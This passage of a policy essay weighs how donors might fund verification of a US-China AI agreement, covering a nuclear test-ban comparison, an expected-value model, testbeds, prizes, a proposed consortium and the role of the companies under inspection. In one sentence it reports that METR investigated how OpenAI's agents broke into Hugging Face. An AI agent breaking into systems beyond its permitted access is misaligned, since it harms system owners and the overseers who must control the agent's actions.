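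Only states tested nuclear weapons, at remote sites under government control. Companies carry out most large AI training runs, often in data centres that also serve customers, so an AI treaty would need national laws that bind laboratories, cloud companies and perhaps chipmakers. Daley draws on Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places a large training cluster somewhere between the two.

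AI also changes much faster. A kiloton meant the same in 1996 as in 1958, so work from the 1960s stayed useful. A limit on computing power can go out of date in months, as developers learn to train an equally capable model with fewer operations or improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. An AI version of the Group of Scientific Experts could not take 20 years. It would need to test in short rounds and revise its methods as chips and models changed.

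Some nuclear agreements also depended partly on both sides accepting that neither could escape destruction in a war. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance may refuse even to warn its rival of a large training run.

### When more assurance leads to more demands

Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Development could continue, and each would have some warning of what the other was doing. The trouble develops in steps:

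1. The verifying party asks for records of how a data centre's chips are used.
2. The records reveal more than compliance. For example, the pattern of use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if AI tools combine it with power readings, satellite images and job advertisements.
3. The inspected party notices this and restricts what it provides.
4. With fewer records, the verifying party is less sure that the other side is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand a higher standard.
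5. The higher standard requires more access, which exposes more secrets.

The test-ban talks offer some evidence for the later steps. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. This was a real possibility, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice, because that depended on the rock, the construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a ban could assume that cheating would be easy and treat any remaining risk as unacceptable, while supporters could point to the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of getting caught.

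The seismic record is weaker evidence for the second step. Better seismographs gave scientists more information about explosions without requiring inspectors to see more of a test site, so they could reduce the need for access. Daley's argument, by contrast, depends on the same records revealing both compliance and secrets in AI verification.

That could change if engineers can separate the two. Daley calls this property "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system reveals whether a rule was kept and little else, and lets the inspected party check what the system collected and passed on. He cites early work that measures and reduces leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but regards it as conjecture that this would work against a state. Cankaya's proposed sealed clusters and one-way fingerprints have the same aim.

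Daley does not think any design can break the cycle completely, because national intelligence agencies will combine treaty records with whatever else they know. He would slow it by having trusted experts test claims of cheating against attack methods agreed in advance, and by requiring evidence from tests before either side can demand more access. Such tests would also need to measure how much secret information is lost. For example, one team could run declared work on a small cluster while a second team, seeing only the agreed reports, tried to work out what the first was training.

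## Where an additional dollar does the most

A donor could pay engineers to finish a network tap, or fund talks that make governments more likely to want one. To choose, the donor needs to estimate how much good each would do. Knowing which shortage limits a verification method isn't enough, because easing that shortage may not be the best use of the next dollar.

### A model of the choice

A simple model uses four quantities:

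- p is the chance that governments want an AI agreement early enough for it to matter.
- r is the chance that good verification technology is ready when they do.
- V is the value of an agreement checked with that technology.
- U is the value of an agreement checked only by intrusive means, such as large-scale inspections.

If governments never want an agreement, the model counts the value as zero. Otherwise:

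expected value = p × [r × V + (1 − r) × U]

This example assumes a 10 per cent chance of an agreement (p) and a 20 per cent chance that the technology to verify it is ready (r). V is the value of an agreement that can be verified, and U is the value of one that cannot. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.01 × (0.2V + 0.8U). Raising r by one point adds 0.01 × 0.1 × (V − U), because the technology helps only if there is an agreement to check, and then adds only the difference between V and U.

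| Value of an agreement with intrusive inspection only | One more point of p | One more point of r |
|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0.002V | 0.001V |
| U = 0.3V | 0.0044V | 0.0007V |
| U = 0.6V | 0.0068V | 0.0004V |

If inspection is worthless without the technology, raising p by one percentage point is worth twice as much as raising r by the same amount. If inspection alone delivers 60 per cent of the value, it is worth 17 times as much as raising r, because most of the benefit comes from having any agreement.

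However, money may raise r more easily than p. Suppose $20 million of engineering would raise r from 20 to 35 per cent. If U is 0.6V, that adds 0.006V, the same as raising p from 10 to about 10.9 per cent. Engineering is therefore the better purchase unless $20 million of political work could raise p by at least that much. If U is zero, political work would have to raise p to 17.5 per cent to match engineering.

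Nobody has measured what $20 million of diplomacy or campaigning achieves. Even a gain of 0.9 points could be hard to produce, because governments have many reasons for their decisions, and a clumsy campaign could lower the chance.

People who expect an agreement have more reason to fund technology than people who doubt one will happen. With p at 30 per cent and U at 0.6V, the same 15-point increase in r is worth as much as a 2.6-point increase in p. Doubters should put more of their money into political work, if they know of any that helps.

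### What changes the estimate

The size of U depends mostly on the rule. It could be well over half of V for a cap on large training runs or a temporary shutdown, but close to zero for a rule on what a model learns, because inspectors can hardly check that.

Inspections also have drawbacks, and people disagree about how serious these are. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposed US-China deal that would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and submit to inspections. It compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which still costs only $14 a month. The comparison is a reason to think U is high, but a treaty might require data centres to admit inspectors from a rival government, while pharmacies admit inspectors from their own. Plan A would also require data centres to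 prove what code they are running, and inspectors cannot check this without better technology.

Timing can halve the value of engineering. A team that starts on an edge tap in January 2027 would finish testing it around the end of 2028. If half of the 10 per cent chance of an agreement falls before then, $20 million of engineering would help only with a later agreement, and its value drops to about 0.4 points of p.

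Uses outside a treaty, by contrast, would make each point of r more valuable. According to an essay from the Institute for Progress, verification hardware could let a developer prove to customers that a model passed its safety tests, or let chipmakers export more widely while limiting how buyers use the chips. If these uses were worth only 5 per cent of V, each point of r would be worth another 0.0005V, more than doubling its value when U is 0.6V. The 15 points would then be worth about two points of p. But the more customers value such uses, the more likely they are to pay for the technology themselves.

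### If better tools make governments more willing

The model so far treats p and r as separate. If working tools create demand, as some people believe, money spent on r also raises p. David (in Somerville) gives a plausible mechanism. Today, a treaty to pause training would probably have to shut data centres down. Good tools would let them keep running, which would make a treaty easier to accept and therefore more likely.

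For one point of r to be worth as much as one point of p, each point of r would have to raise p by 0.94 points when U is 0.6V, or by 0.5 points when U is zero. That is a very strong effect. But a donor compares dollars, and the effect needed to make engineering the better purchase can be much smaller:

| What $20 million of political work would add to p | What $20 million of engineering must add to p to match it, if U = 0.6V | The same, if U = 0 |
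|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1 points | Nothing |
| 2 points | 1.0 point | Nothing |
| 5 points | 3.8 points | Nothing |
| 10 points | 8.4 points | 1.4 points |

In the second row, an additional dollar does more in engineering if better tools raise the chance of an agreement from 10 to 11 per cent. Someone who thinks politics is the main obstacle could still believe that. In the third row, the tools would have to raise the chance to nearly 14 per cent, which is much harder to believe when neither government has publicly asked for them.

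The effect could also be negative. Daley argues that better monitoring can expose more secrets and encourage opponents to demand still more assurance. If 15 points of readiness lowered p by one point and U were 0.6V, the $20 million would do slight harm. Research on devices that reveal less would reduce this risk.

### Six ways to spend the money

| Use | Shortage it eases | Who can pay | How failure would show |
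|---|---|---|---|
| Training fellowships | Specialists | Donors and universities | Most fellows leave the field within a year |
| Shared testbed | Hardware access | Donors and governments, with machines from companies | The machines sit idle, or one firm does most of the work |
| Prizes | Ideas and people from other fields | Donors, perhaps with a government agency as host | Few teams enter, or the winning method fails against a deliberate cheat |
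| Adversarial testing | Expert attackers | Donors for commercial teams, governments for their own | Attackers miss flaws that the organisers planted |
| Pilot verifiable data centre | Evidence that the parts work together | Governments and companies | Costs or delays that no operator would accept |
| Expert exchange with China | Trust and consent | Foundations, if both governments allow it | Delegates keep changing and never test anything together |

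The best use of additional money depends on the size of the budget, because $1 million is too little to buy a rack of AI chips and the field could not staff $100 million of work at once.

### With $1 million

Fellowships are the easiest way to spend $1 million. A ten-week place at MATS costs about $30,000 for the stipend and computing. Assuming teaching and housing bring that to $50,000, $1 million would train 20 people, two-fifths as many as now work in the field. But only a few employers are hiring, so many of the 20 would not find jobs in it. The same money would pay two and a half experienced engineers for a year.

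Paying testers to attack existing security features is probably a better use of the money, because they don't have to wait for anyone to finish a prototype. Many verification methods depend on the same parts of an AI chip, such as secure boot and the memory that stores its secret key. Longview Philanthropy especially wanted testers to look for hardware flaws that nobody can fix after the chip leaves the factory. Finding one early would keep several teams from building on a flawed part.

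Longview described three ways to organise the work: pay a dedicated team, give vetted teams time and equipment to compete, or let anyone try. A dedicated team suits a $1 million budget, which would cover two specialists for a year and a few chips for them to destroy. The funder also needs to know how good the team is at attacking the system. If the organisers secretly planted ten flaws and the team found two, its failure to break the rest of the system would be weak evidence that the system is secure.

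The tests should also record whether an attack left traces. In the classification Longview used, ordinary companies are not looking for ways to break the rules, and no device is likely to stop a state that cheats openly. The devices are mainly useful against cheats who fear discovery, so a successful attack that leaves a broken seal is much less serious than one that leaves no trace.

A prize is another option for cryptographic proofs, since competitors can work on rented computers and start from FlashProve, which is public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times per GPU, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested. A donor could offer $1 million to the first team to reduce the overhead below ten times on the same model. The earlier ZPrize competition produced average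 speed-ups between 2.3 and 11.3 times, according to IFP, so the target would be difficult but not unrealistic.

Investors already pay to make proofs faster, so a prize for finding errors might add more. Anthropic's team confirmed the mathematics of FlashProve's protocol but does not promise that the working code matches it. A donor could pay anyone who makes the code accept a false proof.

Expert meetings with China cost little. If 20 specialists met twice a year at $10,000 each per meeting, and one full-time organiser cost $400,000 a year, the exchange would cost $800,000 a year, or $2.4 million over three years. Engineering adds 0.9 points of p for $20 million, so the exchange would do as much per dollar if it raised the chance of an agreement by only about a tenth of a point.

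Nobody could detect a change that small, and a donor could use the same arithmetic to justify almost any cheap meeting. A better test of the exchange is what the specialists produce. Panda and McKeon have proposed an exchange of verification experts, and IFP wants the official US-China dialogue to discuss which technologies each side would use and whether the two countries or a third party would do the auditing. After a year, the specialists should at least have written a joint list of ways to cheat. After two, they should have tried to break the same device. If they have done neither by then, that would be a good reason to stop the exchange.

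### With $10 million

About $10 million would pay for a shared testbed. A rack-scale system costs about $3 million, two ordinary AI servers perhaps $600,000, and five engineers for three years would cost $6 million, leaving $400,000 for space and electricity. The largest grant in the 2024 hardware round was $1.2 million, so no recipient could have bought a rack-scale system with its grant alone.

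A shared testbed makes other grants more useful. A university team with a $250,000 grant can afford a researcher but has no hardware to attach a network tap to. If ten such teams shared one rack, each would have access to equipment costing twelve times its grant. People trying to defeat the verification methods could use the same machines between experiments.

The staff matter as much as the hardware. Someone has to repair the rack after an experiment damages it, schedule visitors and keep one team from seeing another's secrets. A donor who bought only the chips would probably have an expensive machine that outside teams could not easily use. Donors could tell within a year whether the facility was working by counting how many teams use it each month and how many come back.

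A testbed would also make prizes for identifying workloads practical by supplying the data. Contestants would receive power and temperature readings and try to tell whether the machine was training a model or answering requests. IFP cites early evidence that this may be trivial if nobody is trying to hide the work. The organisers should therefore pay a second group to disguise training as ordinary use, and award the prize to whoever identifies the disguised workloads most accurately.

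$10 million would also cover steady posts for eight engineers for three years, which would cost $9.6 million. Such posts might persuade more people to leave good jobs than fellowships would. Hiring the engineers would still be risky without a place for them to work, so a donor who can afford only one should fund the testbed.

### With $100 million

With $100 million, a funder could pay for the grand challenge that IFP proposes, in which teams make mock treaties and then try to cheat on them. Each team would run real AI work on a cluster drawing less than one megawatt. The treaties might let a team answer users' requests but not train models, or ban it from using a particular model. A panel would first look for weaknesses on paper, partly because practical attacks are unlikely to reveal that someone could blackmail an employee.

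A competition among four teams with 100 chips each, at $30,000 per chip, would need $12 million of hardware. Adding $5 million per team for research and $5 million for prizes and administration brings the total to $37 million. If companies donated the chips, the cash cost would be $25 million. All these figures are assumptions except the limit of 100 chips per team. IFP concedes that even this competition could not match what a leading state would do to break a real treaty.

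A pilot verifiable data centre would use most of the remainder. The nearest published figures are RAND's: $37 million to $50 million for a small secure data centre and $277 million to $345 million for a full commercial version. IFP wants the secure and verifiable projects to be separate, because some verification equipment gives attackers new ways in. The RAND figures are therefore only a rough guide. IFP also expects a complete prototype to take several pilots.

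Building the pilot first would be a mistake, because if the taps later failed adversarial testing, the owner would have to replace them and perhaps redesign the network. A funder could commit $10 million to a testbed at once, release $37 million for the competition when several teams had working equipment, and hold back $50 million for a data centre until at least one design had survived repeated attacks. Teams could plan around the promise of later money, and the funder could keep most of it if nothing worked.

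### The AI Verification Consortium

IFP's main proposal is an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC), led jointly by industry and CAISI, the American government's body for testing AI models. It would decide which facts about AI workloads need checking and by when, then give grants, set up testbeds, run prizes and coordinate a pilot data centre. It would also advise American diplomats. IFP proposed AIVEC in August 2026, and there seems to be no public sign that anyone has created it.

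A consortium would improve coordination, which money alone does not do. Separate donors have funded taps, enclosures and proofs, but no one has been responsible for making sure the parts fit together. Engineers also lack clear goals, which a consortium that included companies and officials could set. IFP thinks a philanthropic consortium could start without the government, but that getting leading AI companies to cooperate closely may require government leadership.

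Companies do offer large contributions when the White House asks. In October 2026, eleven technology firms pledged $2.4 billion of computing credits and scientific tools to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* lists $1 billion from Nvidia and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The White House did not explain how it valued the credits or when the companies would deliver them. AIVEC would have to ask for chips that researchers can open, because credits only let them use chips remotely.

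CAISI may be a weak partner. Senior officials fired a new head of CAISI within days of his appointment, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 by a former White House official with a connection to OpenAI. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of that spring's crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model and could not communicate with other agencies. CAISI may have recovered since, but a donor should avoid a structure in which one dismissal could halt the testbed.

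The safer design is an independent non-profit that owns the hardware and employs the engineers, with CAISI as a partner. American law already allows this kind of partnership for prizes. A federal agency can run a competition with private money and have a non-profit administer it, but the agency may not give donors special treatment.

### A DARPA programme or a single team

IFP also wants DARPA, the American military's research agency, to pay for complete prototypes, while the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for the underlying science. The NSF has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a scheme for problems that universities and companies struggle to solve, so the agency would not need new money from Congress. One per cent of that would be $15 million, nearly four times the 2024 hardware round.

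The Institute for Progress essay on verification hardware proposes a smaller effort, costing about $30 million over three years, to develop a prototype that works in realistic conditions (technology readiness level 5 or 6 out of 9). Industry would then develop it into a product. The essay's author also wrote the main technical report on this kind of hardware, so the estimate comes from an expert with an interest in the project.

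The essay compares two ways to organise the work. A DARPA-style programme can pay several teams to try different designs at once. A focused research organisation is a single non-profit team with a fixed goal and deadline, and can move faster because everyone works together. Competing teams make sense for network taps and enclosures, where nobody yet knows which design will work, and a single team makes sense for fitting the successful parts together.

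DARPA could also recruit attackers from military and intelligence agencies, which a charity cannot do. But Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust equipment from the American military. The programme would help with a treaty only if DARPA published the designs, and it might want to classify the most useful findings about how to defeat them. Research funded by NSF would be easier to publish.

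A donor can help start a DARPA programme that it could not pay for itself. Longview's call invited proposals to scope a larger programme on tamper resistance. Two specialists could do this in six months for about $400,000. If their plan raised the chance of a $30 million programme by just two percentage points, it would bring in an expected $600,000, more than the donor spent.

### Standards that arrive too early

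Both proposals aim for common standards, and a standard can lock in a bad choice. Data centre owners might install thousands of devices that meet it and then resist replacing them when someone finds a flaw.

Recent progress in cryptographic proofs shows how quickly a reasonable judgement can go out of date. The Institute for Progress essay calls these methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Between the AViD workshop in May 2026 and November, the quoted overhead for answering users' requests fell from over 1,000 times to FlashProve's 72 times, though the two figures may not measure the same thing. A consortium that had written its standard in May might have left proofs out altogether. That would have been right for training, where proofs still take far too much computation, but wrong for answering requests.

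AIVEC could standardise the tests before it standardises the devices. It could publish a set of test attacks, a limit on false alarms and a measure of how much secret information leaks, and let any design compete. Chinese engineers could then run the same tests on their own equipment without adopting an American product.

### Money ahead of people

Spread evenly over three years, $100 million would pay for 83 engineers a year at $400,000 each, but the field has about 50 people. If the money arrived before new recruits did, much of it would go to higher pay for existing staff, as Goolsbee found with American research spending.

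Even the $30 million programme, if all of it went on staff, would need 25 people a year, which is half the field. If AIVEC, DARPA and a private donor all started in the same month, they would recruit from the same few teams, and Amodo might lose the engineers testing its taps.

A funder can put money into hardware and prizes even when specialists are hard to hire. It can buy a rack before hiring everyone who will use it, and it keeps the prize money if nobody wins. For salaries, a budget that rises over several years would work better than a large first payment. If a quarter of the engineering posts were still empty after six months at a competitive salary, the next payment should go to training and recruitment instead.

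IFP says a new wave of American philanthropy may pay for verification research, in which case it would rather the NSF spent its limited money elsewhere. Any funder should check what others are paying for before announcing a programme. If salaries are already covered, the next dollar would probably do more if spent on hardware or on paying people to attack the verification systems.

### Depending on the companies to be checked

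AIVEC would rely on AI companies for chips, documents and advice, and any treaty would subject those same companies to inspection. They could steer the consortium towards claims they can easily prove. A company might gladly help verify which model answered a customer's question, but be much less enthusiastic about a device that detects undeclared training.

Outside checks on AI companies can already depend on those companies' money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of AI computing credits, which OpenAI paid for. OpenAI could have limited the inquiry by giving less, though this does not mean METR's findings were wrong. A $1 million grant could have paid for the computing more than twice over.

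CAISI's voluntary testing has a similar problem. Tech Policy Press objects that companies choose which models to submit, which "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI in January 2026 on the principle that AI companies should not audit themselves (Fortune, 2026). But the audits Brundage describes in *The Launch of AVERI* require deep access to information that only the companies hold.

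A consortium needs the companies, but it can limit what they control. The companies could donate the hardware instead of lending it, so that they couldn't withdraw it after an embarrassing result. They could advise on the list of facts to verify but not vote on it. The consortium could publish every successful attack after a fixed delay for repairs, and pay its attackers without using money from AI companies or chipmakers. At $400,000 per engineer-year, an independent team of five attackers would cost $2 million a year. If the companies refused to join on those terms, donors would still have the testbed they had bought, and they would know that verification was limited by access.
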